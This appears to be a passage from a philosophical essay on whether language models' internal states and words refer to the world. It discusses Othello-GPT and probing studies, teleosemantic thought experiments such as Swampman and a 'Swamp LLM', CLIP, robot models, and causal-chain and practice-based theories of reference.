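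A model of human games can reasonably be sensitive to the opening, which may give clues about who is playing. But the invalid games suggest that the model relied partly on the habits of strong players, which became an unreliable guide once the replacement moves broke the pattern. Yuan and Søgaard's results are consistent with this. Their models made illegal moves 14% to 45% of the time when trained on 200,000 random games, but only 3% to 14% of the time when trained on fewer than 133,000 championship games. Expert games seem to make legal moves easier to guess without tracking the complete board. However, the synthetic version of Othello-GPT was also trained on more than a hundred times as many games, so the difference in reliability may have more than one cause.

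Cao and colleagues found that even the synthetic version gave some probability to illegal moves, and that the total grew during a game, reaching 7.1% by move 58. They also trained linear probes that distinguished legal moves from illegal ones, and one kind of rule violation from another. This extends the evidence from the position of the discs to the rules of the game, but the researchers acknowledge that it is only correlational.

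Studies of chess have produced similar findings, so the result isn't limited to Othello, though both games have fixed boards and strict rules. Li and colleagues took their approach from a 2021 study by Toshniwal and colleagues, whose model learned to predict legal chess moves. Its predictions suggested that it tracked the board. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Karvonen as evidence that chess-playing models have comparable representations of the board.

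### Whether the board is outside language

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that a list of Othello moves, together with the rules, determines exactly one board state. A sceptic could conclude that the board state is only a complicated property of the transcript, much as the number of vowels is a property of a sentence, and that Othello-GPT has therefore learned only about strings of tokens.

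A transcript determines the board only in combination with the rules, which no individual transcript contains, so the comparison with vowels is misleading. Chawla and colleagues, for example, study variants of Othello in which the same list of moves produces different boards. The edits to unreachable boards are also evidence against the sceptic's view. Such a board is not a property of any legal transcript, yet the model's predictions fitted the position of the discs.

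But it doesn't follow that the state is about physical discs. Nobody played the 20 million synthetic games. The program that generated them had to work out which moves were legal, so it presumably kept a record of each position in memory, which influenced the moves in the training data. The model's state could be about this record or about an abstract position in a game, both of which are different from the tokens. People did play the championship games, but the evidence that the model tracks a board is weaker for those games.

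Suppose a scorekeeper at a championship writes down the wrong square. The discs on the table then differ from the board that the transcript implies, and Othello-GPT's internal state will match the implied board. This is a mistake only if training kept the state because it tracked the boards in front of players, rather than the boards that transcripts imply. The two would almost always have matched in the training games, so researchers can't determine which it was from the experiments on Othello-GPT. The same problem arises when a text gets the capital of Australia wrong, but in that case researchers can at least find many real texts that disagree with the facts.

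### From a closed game to open text

Othello-GPT shows that next-token training can produce an internal state that tracks a hidden situation, and that the model can use this state to predict tokens. It is a counterexample to the claim that such training can only produce statistics about which tokens occur together. It doesn't show how often training on ordinary text has the same result.

An Othello transcript fully determines the state of the board, but a story may never mention where the key is. A model may still be able to track such hidden facts. Cao and colleagues cite experiments with sequences from a random process with hidden states, in which the models' activations linearly represented the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far.

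The many shortcuts in ordinary text matter more. In a game of random legal moves, players have no habits, and little except the board helps predict the next move. Ordinary writing is more like a championship game, because people repeat familiar phrases and opinions and often say what others expect. Lin and colleagues also suspect that Othello-GPT is much too large for its task, so it has plenty of room for rules about particular squares. A language model has to share its parameters among far more subjects, which might force it to find more general rules or leave it without a detailed state for most of them.

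### Colours, places and dates

A model trained only on text can still have activations for colour words that reflect how colours look. Williams describes a 2021 study in which Abdou and colleagues gave three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, prompts containing colour words. They compared the resulting activations with CIELAB, a system that describes each colour with three coordinates. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations. The match was modest but statistically significant. The study was correlational, so it doesn't show that the models used these similarities.

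Gurnee and Tegmark found that linear probes on the activations of Llama 2 and Pythia models could estimate where a named place is and when a named event happened. Along some directions in the activations, events were ordered by date. This evidence is also correlational, and the results on static word vectors suggest that some of it may reflect little more than which words a name tends to occur with.

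Garg re-examined four well-known claims about language models, including the claims about geography and the Othello board, comparing each with a baseline he calculated from the input text alone. Some claims held up, but the text largely explained the results behind others.

Chen and colleagues (2023) trained probes to estimate latitude and longitude from the activations of DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They then asked the models which country a city, such as Tokyo, was in, while moving the activations closer to or further from the values that the probe associated with the city's true coordinates. Moving them further away made the answers much worse, while moving them closer helped only slightly. The directions found by the probes therefore affected the answers, but the experiment doesn't establish what those directions represent.

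In another intervention study, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) gave models a prompt that stated the capital of France and then asked for the capital of Poland. In certain layers, a model added a particular vector to its activations, which changed the likely output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers copied this vector into other prompts, it pushed the output from "China" towards "Beijing" and from "Somalia" towards "Mogadishu". The intervention had no effect in 37% of the capital-city cases, and in many others it made the right city more probable without changing the model's final answer.

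This study provides better evidence about relations than a separate probe for each city would. The same change takes the model from many countries to their capitals, so the model seems to use a relation these pairs share. That relation could be between a country and its seat of government, or between words that often occur together. The examples of Poland and China can't distinguish the two, because both relations give the same answer.

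### People and objects in a story

A language model might also keep a state for each person or object in a story and update it as the story continues. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) looked for such states in two language models they had fine-tuned on artificial tasks in ordinary English. They reported that the activations encoded information about the situation, at least weakly. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite this study as part of growing evidence that language models have states for the things a text mentions and the relations between them, and that these states influence what the models write.

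If this holds for large models in general, it would be the closest parallel to Othello-GPT in ordinary language. But a state that tracks a fictional key has no real key to refer to. The finding is therefore relevant to real things only if the model uses the same kind of state for a news report or a repair manual.

### Two mappings that fit equally well

Much of this evidence consists of structural correspondences, in which relations among a model's activations match relations among colours or places. Such correspondences are very easy to find, so a match alone is not enough to infer, as some researchers do, that the activations represent the colours or places.

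Suppose a model's activations for Perth, Adelaide and Sydney lie at positions 1, 2 and 3 along some direction. Adelaide's activation is between the other two, just as the city lies between the others from west to east. Pairing each activation with its own city therefore preserves the relation of being between, but so does another pairing:

| Position of the activation | First mapping | Second mapping |
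|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perth | Sydney |
| 2 | Adelaide | Adelaide |
| 3 | Sydney | Perth |

The structure gives no reason to prefer the first mapping, because it also fits things unrelated to Australia, such as a chihuahua, a beagle and a greyhound in order of size. The activation at position 1 does appear when a prompt contains the word "Perth", but choosing the first mapping on that basis relies on a causal connection as well as the structure, and that connection is with the word, not the city.

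The mathematician Max Newman raised a more general version of the problem in 1928, in a reply to Bertrand Russell. Let A be a set of internal states with a relation R among them, and let B be any set with the same number of members. Choose any one-to-one pairing f of A with B, and define a relation on B:

S = {(f(a), f(b)) : (a, b) is in R}.

The pairing f now preserves the structure because we defined S so that it would. So unless we restrict which relations count, a set of states corresponds to some structure in the world as long as the world contains enough things. Requiring a natural relation, such as distance, excludes the most artificial cases, but not the reversed order of cities or the three dogs.

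### Correspondences that a model exploits

Williams accepts, for the sake of argument, that structural correspondence can help explain representation. But he argues that a system must exploit the correspondence in a way that explains its success at some task. His main example is a rat finding its way through a maze. Some cells in its hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in navigation, become active when the rat is in particular places. Cells for neighbouring places are strongly connected. According to several models of route planning, the rat's brain uses these connections to find a short path to a goal, and the path is good only if the connections match the layout of the maze.

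A system exploits the relations among its internal states only if those relations affect what it does. Shea gives the example of neurons that differ slightly in colour. Their shades might happen to correspond to something in the world, but presumably nothing in the brain responds to them. Williams thinks Merullo and colleagues' vector for capitals is the sort of evidence that could show a language model responds to relations between its activations. Each proposed correspondence needs its own test, since a model might use one relation and ignore others.

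The correspondence must also help explain success. For example, distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain uses the distances between those patterns, their match with the asteroids doesn't help explain why the frog catches flies.

Whether a language model succeeds depends on its task, which Williams derives from its training. Like Coelho Mollo and Millière, he argues that pretraining gives a model only the task of predicting text, while RLHF can add the task of giving true answers.

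Williams accepts that a pretrained model might use the real relations between countries and capitals to predict text. It might equally use statistical relations between the names of countries and cities. He concludes that which of these pretrained models use is an open empirical question. He thinks the second task of models trained with RLHF is an additional reason to expect them to have states that correspond to the real world, but he doesn't claim that anyone has demonstrated such states in either kind of model.

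Othello-GPT comes closer than any of the language models to meeting Williams's conditions. Editing a disc on the model's internal board makes that board less like the actual one, and the model then predicts moves that are illegal in the actual game. Its success at predicting moves therefore depends on how well the two boards match. Chen and colleagues' experiment has the same form, but Williams objects to their measure of success. They counted correct answers about geography, but their models had no RLHF, so the relevant measure was how well the models predicted text. They also didn't compare geography with other structures that could have explained the result.

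Williams proposes adjusting a model's activations in two ways and comparing the results. One adjustment would make them match the real relations between countries and capitals more closely, and the other would make them match which country and city names most often occur together. These patterns may differ for Australia and Nigeria, whose names may appear more often with "Sydney" and "Lagos" than with their capitals. For a pretrained model, the adjustment that improved text prediction more would indicate which structure the model uses. For a model trained with RLHF, researchers would instead compare how true its answers were after each adjustment.

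The experiment could rule out simple statistics about which names occur together. It would be less able to rule out a subtler textual pattern, such as which city people name after "the capital of Australia is". Where writers are reliable, that pattern matches the facts, so any adjustment that brought the activations closer to one would also bring them closer to the other. To separate the two, researchers would need subjects on which many writers make the same mistake, and a model that had learned enough about those subjects to track the facts anyway.

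## Duplicates, image models and robots as tests of the account

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a state's content depends partly on why evolution or training kept it, but probes and causal interventions show only how the state works now. Philosophers test how much this history matters by imagining two systems that are identical except in how they came about.

### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person. Suppose the person owns a greyhound called Bella. Swampman walks to the owner's house, calls "Bella" and fills her bowl. But he has never met her, and neither evolution nor learning shaped his brain. As Landau and Keren explain, classical teleosemantics relies on a history of evolution or learning to fix content. It therefore implies that nothing in Swampman's brain is about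 Bella or anything else.

Many people find this hard to believe, since he treats the dog exactly as her owner would. The forum post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* describes a reply from David Papineau, who compares teleosemantics to the claim that water is H₂O. We can imagine a different chemical that behaves just like water, but that isn't evidence against the claim about actual water. In the same way, a theory of content in actual creatures doesn't have to fit every creature we can imagine.

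Dropping the historical requirement also creates a problem. The post points out that there is so much gas in the universe that somewhere, for an instant, its particles will spell "1+1=2". If something can have meaning just by being arranged as though for a purpose, then those particles express a truth of arithmetic. Requiring a history denies meaning to the gas, but also to Swampman.

James Diacoumis, commenting on the post, tries to distinguish Swampman from the gas on the grounds that Swampman has mechanisms that produce internal states and others that use them, while the gas has neither. He would attribute content to Swampman's states because of what they do now. He admits that this may leave the content underdetermined, since several users of a state could fit the same process and Swampman has no history of selection to decide between them.

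### Two lucky language models

Two similar cases involve language models. In the first, Swamp LLM, a network's random starting parameters happen to match a trained model's. Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter version takes up 14 gigabytes, or 112 billion bits, so the chance of matching it by tossing a coin for each bit would be 1 in 2 to the power of 112 billion. Swamp LLM would write whatever the trained model writes. But no training process preserved any of its states, so Coelho Mollo and Millière's account implies that none of them refers to anything.

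In the second case, Lucky Pre-Training, a model learns only to predict text but happens to end up with the parameters of a model that has also had preference fine-tuning. This model has a learning history, but no stage of it favored an answer because it was true.

| Model | What explains its parameters | Which functions its states can have |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | predicting text, then judges' preference for true answers | those from pretraining and those from fine-tuning |
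| Lucky Pre-Training | predicting text, and luck | only those from pretraining |
| Swamp LLM | luck | none |

Papineau's reply is appealing here because neither coincidence will ever happen, but a similar one easily could. Suppose two companies fine-tune copies of one model on the same ten pairs of answers about capital cities. The first company's judges know the capitals and choose the true answer each time. The second company tosses a coin for each pair, and the true answer happens to win all ten, a 1 in 1,024 chance. If the companies use the same settings and present the pairs in the same order, the two models end up with exactly the same parameters.

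If Sydney were the capital of Australia, the first company's judges would have chosen "Sydney", but the second company's coins would have landed the same way. So the facts explain which answers won only at the first company. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, fine-tuning could have given a state in the first model the function of tracking capitals, but it couldn't have done so for the same state in the second.

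No test of the models themselves could reveal this difference. A probe would get the same score on both, and editing the same activation would change their answers in the same way. Researchers would need the companies' records to find out what the state refers to. Williams's account has the same problem, because it also uses a model's training to decide what counts as success for the model.

### A short history of success

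Shea accepts that Swampman's states would have no settled content at first. But Landau and Keren report that he thinks they could acquire it once Swampman began to interact with his surroundings, learn from feedback and develop stable patterns of success. If Bella ignored the food in her bowl and Swampman learned to buy another brand, the state that guided him would start to have its own history. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't seem to require a long history either, since they allow that a few examples in a prompt may give a model's states new functions.

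Swamp LLM couldn't acquire a history just by talking to people, because a model's parameters stay fixed during ordinary use. Developers would have to train it further, or at least test it and keep it because its answers were true. Suppose they spend one afternoon fine-tuning it on preferences that favor true answers. It still says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and it computes that answer in almost the same way as before. On this account, one of its states now refers to Canberra, although none of its states referred to anything before the fine-tuning.

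This makes content look like a poor explanation of behaviour. The model behaved the same way without the content, so the content can't have produced the answer. In their Brains Blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a good theory of content for neural networks should help predict what happens when researchers intervene on a state. These predictions are the same for the two companies' models, although the models' contents may differ on Coelho Mollo and Millière's account.

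They could answer that content explains why a system succeeds, not how it moves from one state to the next. A key that a locksmith cut for a door and a scrap of metal that happens to have the same shape will both open it, and the shape alone explains how. But only the key has that shape because of the lock. Similarly, the first company's model gives true answers about capitals partly because of where the capitals are, whereas the second company's model gives them by luck.

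That explains why training kept the model's activations, but it doesn't help someone who can already examine them to predict the model's next answer. The history does help to decide what counts as a mistake. If a model answers "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital, whether it has failed depends on whether the relevant state has the function of tracking capitals or popular opinion, and the way the state works now may be compatible with both. A theory that gives duplicates the same content therefore needs another way to determine what counts as a mistake.

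### A model trained on recorded lives

Coelho Mollo and Millière's account is about why a system's states persist, whereas the belief that images or a body would solve the grounding problem is about what the system receives and does. Their 2023 preprint separates the two with a thought experiment. Scientists fit millions of people at birth with a sensorigraph, an implant that perfectly records everything they see, hear and feel, and every movement they make. The scientists then train a neural network, the S-model, on the recordings. An encoder turns each chunk of a recording, for example five seconds, into a vector. The network learns to predict the next chunk from the earlier ones, and a decoder turns its prediction back into sights, sounds and movements.

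The S-model would connect the word "dog" to barking, the feel of fur and the movement of throwing a ball, so it would have as much sensorimotor grounding as possible. But it would learn by predicting the next item in a sequence, as a language model does, and it would have only recordings of people who have touched dogs, never having touched one itself. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that sensorimotor grounding doesn't guarantee referential grounding. They place language models, image models and the S-model on a continuum, since all learn from traces of human life but some traces carry more information about the world.

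The thought experiment shows that the two kinds of grounding are different, but not that the S-model would lack referential grounding. Their argument about pretraining suggests that it would often have it, because tracking the facts would often predict the recordings better than shortcuts do. If a dog runs behind a sofa, for example, tracking its position and speed helps predict when the recorded person will see it again. What the person sees also depends on the dog itself, not on what a writer believes about dogs. If records of Othello moves can select for states that track a board, recordings of whole lives should be able to select for states that track dogs.

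### CLIP and matching pictures with captions

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learns from pictures and their captions. One network turns each picture into a vector, and another does the same for each caption. Training makes the vectors similar when a picture and caption belong together and dissimilar when they don't. For picture i in a batch, the loss is

Lᵢ = − log(exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ)),

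where sᵢⱼ is a scaled measure of how similar the vector for picture i is to the vector for caption j. Suppose a batch contains a greyhound in the snow, a bowl of fruit and a red bus. If the greyhound picture scores 4 with its own caption and 1 with each of the others, the model gives the right caption a probability of about 0.91, and the loss is about 0.09. If all three scores are equal, the loss is about 1.10. Training also does the same calculation in the other direction, choosing among the pictures for each caption.

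Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that CLIP's states carry information about the world, since people take photographs of real things and describe them. They also grant CLIP a little sensorimotor grounding, because it connects words with pictures. But in 2023 they saw no obvious way for CLIP's training to give it functions that depend on the world, and concluded that it lacks referential grounding. In training, the correct caption is the one that came with the picture, so if someone has labelled a photo of a whippet "greyhound", matching the two lowers the loss.

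Truth isn't part of the next-token prediction objective either, but Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that tracking the world can be a means of predicting text. The same reasoning applies to CLIP. Greyhounds can appear in millions of different photographs, and people can describe each photograph in many ways. The thing in front of the camera is usually what a photograph and its caption have in common. Representing the dog could therefore be an efficient way to match photographs with captions, just as tracking a key could be an efficient way to predict a story.

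Whether CLIP does this depends on the shortcuts available. In the batch of three, recognising snow is enough to find the right caption. If the batch also contains a husky in the snow, the model has to tell the dogs apart, but it may still be able to match captions without learning who did what to whom, because a random batch will rarely contain both "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog". Coelho Mollo and Millière cite work by Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) suggesting that this kind of training severely limits how much grammatical structure a model learns. So CLIP might have states about dogs but few about who is chasing whom.

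By the standard that Coelho Mollo and Millière apply to text, CLIP is a reasonable candidate for reference to visible things. Othello has exact rules and photographs don't, and the interventions on Othello-GPT provide evidence we lack for CLIP. These differences would justify leaving the question open, but not concluding that CLIP fails to refer.

Their more general claim, that receiving pictures isn't enough, doesn't depend on this verdict. If developers shuffled the captions at random before training, the model would receive the same pictures and words, but tracking whether a picture shows a dog would no longer help it match pictures to captions. The claim also applies to fine-tuned models. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that a model that processes images could acquire the right functions if people fine-tuned it for truthful answers, as they do with text.

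### A language model attached to a robot

SayCan, which Ahn and colleagues described in 2022, combined a language model with a robot. When somebody said "bring me an apple", the language model broke the request into steps such as finding an apple and picking it up. Other software then controlled the robot's movements. The developers gave the language model examples of suitable steps in its prompt but didn't train it on whether the robot succeeded.

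If the robot had dropped every apple, the language model's parameters would have stayed the same. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore conclude that the robot did nothing to ground the language model's states. Any state that already referred to apples would still do so because of the model's earlier training. The prompt couldn't easily supply a standard of accuracy either, because the steps were goals. The sentence "The apple is on the table" is supposed to fit the world, whereas the robot achieves the goal of picking up the apple by changing the world.

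The 2023 preprint contrasts SayCan with an agent that Hill and colleagues trained in a virtual room in 2020. The agent first explored the room and, when it looked at an unfamiliar object, received a sentence such as "This is a dax". The researchers then moved everything around, told the agent to pick up a dax and rewarded it only if it chose the right object. Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that the agent's states refer to the objects, although both are virtual. A physical body thus matters less to them than a connection between what happens to the objects and what the system learns.

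### Training on what happens to the apple

By 2026 robotics had moved towards systems that are harder to divide into a language model and a body. In the Brains Blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss vision-language-action models such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series. Developers train these models on images, language, the robot's joint positions, movement records and task descriptions. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training keeps at least some internal states because they help the system choose actions that change the world in the intended way.

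The strength of this argument depends on what counts as success in training. If a robot only learns to copy recorded movements, the right movement is the one in the recording, even if the apple fell. If developers keep only the recordings in which the apple reached the bowl, what happened to real apples helps determine what the robot learns. The connection between real apples and learning is closer still if the robot makes its own attempts and receives a reward only when an apple lands in the bowl. A state that carries information about the apple's location would then persist because it helped the gripper close in the right place.

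Training on physical success avoids a weakness in the argument from preference fine-tuning. Raters who share a mistaken belief about Australia's capital can reward the wrong answer, but a gripper can close around an apple only if the apple is there, whatever anyone believes. The robot may still learn the wrong lesson if, for instance, the apple was always on a blue plate and it learned to reach for blue. But the plate is also outside language, so the robot's internal state would be about something in the room whether it tracked the apple or the plate. For objects within a robot's reach, physical success therefore supports a stronger case for reference than raters' approval does. This case doesn't extend to uranium or ancient cities, which the robot never handles.

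Wojciech Kryszak, who commented on the blog post, wondered why Coelho Mollo and Millière didn't consider images and bodies together, with feedback from the system's actions. He thought their remarks about the newer robots came close to admitting that such feedback could make a decisive difference. On their account, though, feedback makes that difference by changing what training selects for. Cojocariu would ask for more, because he thinks a child who learns the word "cat" already has a connection to cats, built through encounters that she experienced from her own point of view and that mattered to her. Rewarding a robot for moving an apple wouldn't obviously give it a connection like this.

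In the version of their paper published in 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière still hold that language models can refer to the world without images or a body. SayCan is enough to show, as they claim, that adding a body isn't sufficient for referential grounding. To show that a body isn't necessary, they need at least one model that has referentially grounded states despite being trained only on text, so this part of their claim depends on their arguments from preference fine-tuning and pretraining.

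### Notes, tools and the part that has content

Many chatbots can now search for documents, run code and save notes for later conversations. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what in such a system has content. It might be the underlying language model, a part that makes plans, the temporary state of the whole system, or a process that passes repeatedly between the model and its tools. They suggest AI systems may need a modular theory in which different parts acquire content through different histories and roles.

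Suppose an owner tells a chatbot that their greyhound, Bella, is allergic to chicken. The model saves the note "Bella: no chicken" in a file. A week later the owner asks for a recipe, the software adds the note to the prompt, and the model suggests beef. The note carries information about Bella, and the system uses that information, since changing "chicken" to "beef" in the file would change the recipe. But no training process kept the note, because it was written after training.

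Teleosemantics can account for new representations. A beaver's slap on the water represents danger at that place and time, even though no earlier slap was about that danger, because evolution shaped how beavers produce slaps and respond to them. If developers trained the model to write and use notes, and rewarded it when the notes led to accurate answers, then a note could get its content from that training. If they instead attached a file to a finished model, the case would be more like SayCan. The activations that the note produces might have content from earlier training, but the note itself would mean something only because people, or the model, could read it.

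The question matters when the chatbot makes a mistake. If it recommends chicken, the note may wrongly read "no beef", the search may have returned a note about another dog, or the model may have failed to use a correct note. Coelho Mollo and Millière think a theory of content should identify which states carry the content. With a modular theory, we could trace the mistake to the file, the search or the model, whereas with a theory that gave content only to the whole system, we could say only that the system was wrong about Bella.

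Tools also change how a system is connected to the world. Cojocariu objected that a trained model doesn't change when the things it describes do. But if the chatbot consults a thermometer outside the house before recommending a jacket for Bella, a fall in temperature changes its activations without anyone reporting the cold. The thermometer improves the flow of information, but it doesn't supply the history of learning that the system needs to use the reading properly.

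### Contents that don't match human concepts

So far, the things a state might represent have been ones that people already have words for, such as greyhounds, capitals and popular beliefs. But Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's contents can be "alien". If so, some of its states may track things that people don't group together, even though people wrote the training text.

For example, a model might have a single state that becomes active for greyhounds, lemon trees and outdoor taps, because people write about covering all three before a frost. No ordinary concept groups them together. A researcher who trained a probe for greyhounds might find this state and conclude that it misrepresents lemon trees as dogs. But if training kept the state because it tracked things that need protection from frost, the state represented the trees correctly and the researcher mislabelled it.

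Othello-GPT is a mild example of this in a real model. Linear probes did poorly when researchers labelled the discs "black" and "white", but succeeded when they labelled them "mine" and "yours". That distinction was easy to recognise once someone had thought of it. Other distinctions may have no short description in any human language, and researchers can use a probe to find only the properties they think to label.

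Such contents would still be about the world, so they are no objection to referential grounding. But they complicate the claim that grounded states give a chatbot's sentences intrinsic meaning. A reader takes "Greyhounds need a jacket in cold weather" to be about greyhounds. If the state behind "greyhounds" is about things that need protection from frost, the sentence may have an intrinsic meaning that differs from the reader's interpretation.

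## Other theories of reference and what they say of the two routes

Many philosophers think "greyhound" in a chatbot's answer refers to greyhounds because of how English speakers use the word, whatever happens inside the chatbot. They would therefore reject the assumption that a sentence means whatever the activations behind it represent, which would allow "greyhound" to mean something no reader would guess.

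Whether a model's internal states refer to anything is therefore a separate question from whether its words do. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer the two together, because they think a model's outputs get their meaning from the states that produce them. Grindrod, in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, thinks the two questions need different theories. An edge detector in the visual cortex doesn't get its content from a community of speakers, so a theory of mental content has to explain how a state can refer without one. But a girl who says "uranium" is using a word that had a meaning before she was born. Referring with a word is less demanding in this respect, so a model's words might refer even if none of its states do.

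### Chains of borrowed names

Saul Kripke argued that people can refer to someone they know almost nothing about. A man whose only belief about Einstein is that Einstein invented the atomic bomb is wrong, but he is still talking about Einstein, because he got the name from people who got it from others, in a chain that leads back to Einstein.

Mandelkern and Linzen apply this idea to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, adapt one of their examples, though they reject the conclusion. Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. The proof was really Gödel's. When Lucy repeats the claim to her teacher, she says something false about Peano, so she must have referred to him. The argument about models is:

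1. A speaker can refer with a name she picked up from people who use it to refer, even if she has never met its bearer and has only false beliefs about him.
2. A language model picks up names from text in which people used them to refer.
3. Reference requires nothing else that a model lacks.

A model that writes "Peano" therefore refers to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen also use this point to respond to Bender and Koller's octopus argument, which assumes that a model receives only the forms of words. They say it receives "forms with particular histories of meaningful use".

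Steffen Koch also relies on Kripke's chains. A reply to him, *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, objects that training breaks the chain. Developers use people's sentences as data about which words follow which, as a researcher might count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without considering what Kant meant. The essay contrasts this with a bank's automatic e-mail to "Samuel", sent to an account shared by a father and son of that name. Nobody at the bank has either man in mind, but the name still refers to the father because he entered it on a form to refer to himself and the bank's computer passed it on.

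The essay argues that ChatGPT lacks any intention to refer, even a remote one like the bank's. Kripke required people who pick up a name to intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. If someone hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to her pet aardvark, it doesn't refer to the emperor when she calls the aardvark. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be very lightweight, since many speakers couldn't describe it. They see no clear argument for or against models having one.

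Training is also more sensitive to how people use names than the comparison with counting suggests. A model's predictions after "Napoleon" depend on what people wrote about him, which differs from what they write about aardvarks, whereas the number of times "and" occurs in a book doesn't depend on whom the book's names refer to. Training therefore preserves much of the pattern of a name's use, although that isn't the same as intending to preserve its reference.

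The essay argues that ChatGPT's answers have meaning, and that they are true or false for much the same reason that a thermostat's reading is. A thermostat that displays 70.3°F has no intentions, but its designers built it to display the true temperature. On this account, the meaning of ChatGPT's answers doesn't depend on readers, but it does depend on the designers. It therefore isn't the kind of meaning Harnad was looking for, which doesn't come from other minds.

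If the chain theory is right, pretraining only has to supply names that already have a history of use. It needn't select any state for tracking the world, and RLHF is unnecessary. On the essay's theory, RLHF can contribute by helping the designers build a system that gives true answers.

### Names with many bearers

A name's history often leads back to more than one person. Cappelen and Dever propose that a name in an AI system refers to the dominant causal source of the information the system associates with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If most of what a model associates with the name comes from a famous boxer, then on this proposal the model would refer to the boxer even when it told another Muhammad his credit score.

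This is a good objection to a theory that considers only training, but a chatbot also receives names from its users. If an owner writes that Bella is allergic to chicken and the chatbot replies "Give Bella beef", the name plausibly refers to the owner's dog, however many other Bellas the training text mentions. The relevant chain runs through the prompt, as the bank's chain ran through the form. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow for something similar when they set aside outputs that piggy-back on a user's prompt.

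Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, thinks chains suit proper names, while a model's internal map of similarities suits words for colours. He rejects the view that only chatbots trained on human feedback can refer. He attributes this view to Coelho Mollo and Millière, although they also argue that pretraining can be enough. If a pretrained model were already so good that fine-tuning changed nothing, the view he rejects would imply that the fine-tuned copy refers and the original doesn't, although the two are identical.

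Coelho Mollo and Millière could avoid this result, because a procedure that changes nothing in the model may not give its states a new function. The earlier case of two companies is harder for them, because in that case informed judges and lucky coin tosses make the same changes to a model.

### People who have met the dog

Gareth Evans thought that an intention to use a name as others do wasn't enough to preserve its reference. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland, and it became the island's name through a misunderstanding.

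Evans proposed that each name belongs to a naming practice, in which a community associates a body of information with the name's bearer. Some people are producers, who can recognise the bearer and add new information from their own dealings with it. Others are consumers, who use the name by drawing on information they have stored. Bella's owner and her vet are producers for the name "Bella", while a neighbour who has only heard about her allergy is a consumer. The neighbour still refers to Bella, just as people today refer to Aristotle.

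Grindrod argues that language models are consumers, because they store information about the bearers of names and can use it flexibly, for example by rephrasing an answer or expanding on it. He cites studies in which models such as BERT and GPT-2 could often identify whether a name belonged to a person, a place or an organisation, without special training for the task. But models can't be producers, because they have no dealings with the bearers. Grindrod therefore thinks the sceptics are partly right, since a model's words connect to the world only because other speakers maintain the connection.

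Evans required speakers to intend to take part in a particular practice, partly to settle which of a name's several bearers they mean. Grindrod drops this requirement and suggests, following Eliot Michaelson, that the later conversation could settle which one they mean instead. For example, if the chatbot goes on to discuss greyhounds' diets, that would count in favour of "Bella" having referred to the dog.

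A name can also keep referring to its bearer when the people who use it share mistaken beliefs about that bearer. If raters reward a model for saying that Australia's capital is Sydney, the model can still refer to Australia. Shared mistakes, which threaten the argument from preference fine-tuning, are therefore much less of a problem for this theory. Pretraining has to provide enough of the information associated with a name, and RLHF can correct or distort that information. But RLHF can't make a model a producer, because it gives the model people's judgements about text and no dealings with the things the text describes. A robot that learned to recognise Bella would be a better candidate for a producer.

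### Words with a history of success

Grindrod also draws on Millikan's theory of language, which resembles her account of the beaver's tail slap. On this theory, people keep using a word partly because its effect on hearers benefits both speakers and hearers often enough. For example, when a mother says "dog", her son looks out for a dog. Millikan calls such an effect a stabilising function. A particular use of the word has this function because of the word's history, even if the speaker has no special intention on that occasion.

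Grindrod argues that the function of the word "dog" helps explain why a language model writes it, because the model has learned which factors lead people to use the word. When ants trace "dog" in the sand, by contrast, the word's function has nothing to do with why the letters are there. Grindrod also contrasts language models with a simple program that always picks the word most likely to follow the previous one, which captures only rudimentary facts about why people use words.

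The model and the simple program seem to differ in degree, since the program's statistics also exist because people talk about dogs. Grindrod acknowledges a more important difference between models and people, which is that a model gets the function from an analysis of past uses, whereas a mother who says "dog" usually wants her son to understand her. In pretraining, no hearer responds to anything the model writes.

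Preference fine-tuning could supply these hearers. Raters read the model's sentences and respond to them, which affects the sentences it produces later. They can play this role without knowing the facts, because a rater who wrongly prefers "Sydney" still understands the word. Grindrod, who considers fine-tuning too marginal to decide whether a model's states refer, doesn't make this argument. But the argument fits Millikan's theory well, and it would give RLHF a role in the meaning of a model's words even if RLHF never selected a state for tracking the truth.

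### Taking part in a practice

Suppose a chatbot tells a woman that Paris is the capital of France. She can infer that Paris is in France and that Lyon isn't the capital, and she can challenge the answer if she doubts it. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, argues from exchanges like this one that language models already take part in linguistic practice:

1. To take part in a linguistic practice is to make contributions that others can draw inferences from, challenge and correct, and to respond appropriately when they do.
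2. Language models do this.
3. Communicative intentions, causal links and selected functions may help to explain other things about language, but taking part doesn't require them.

In support of the third premise, Leighton points out that a two-year-old who says "want" and points at a cookie communicates without complicated intentions about what her listener will recognise. If someone absent-mindedly scribbles "It's raining", a passer-by can still use the note to decide whether to take an umbrella. Leighton doesn't claim that models are responsible speakers. They can respond to norms, but they don't treat what they say as commitments that others can hold them to.

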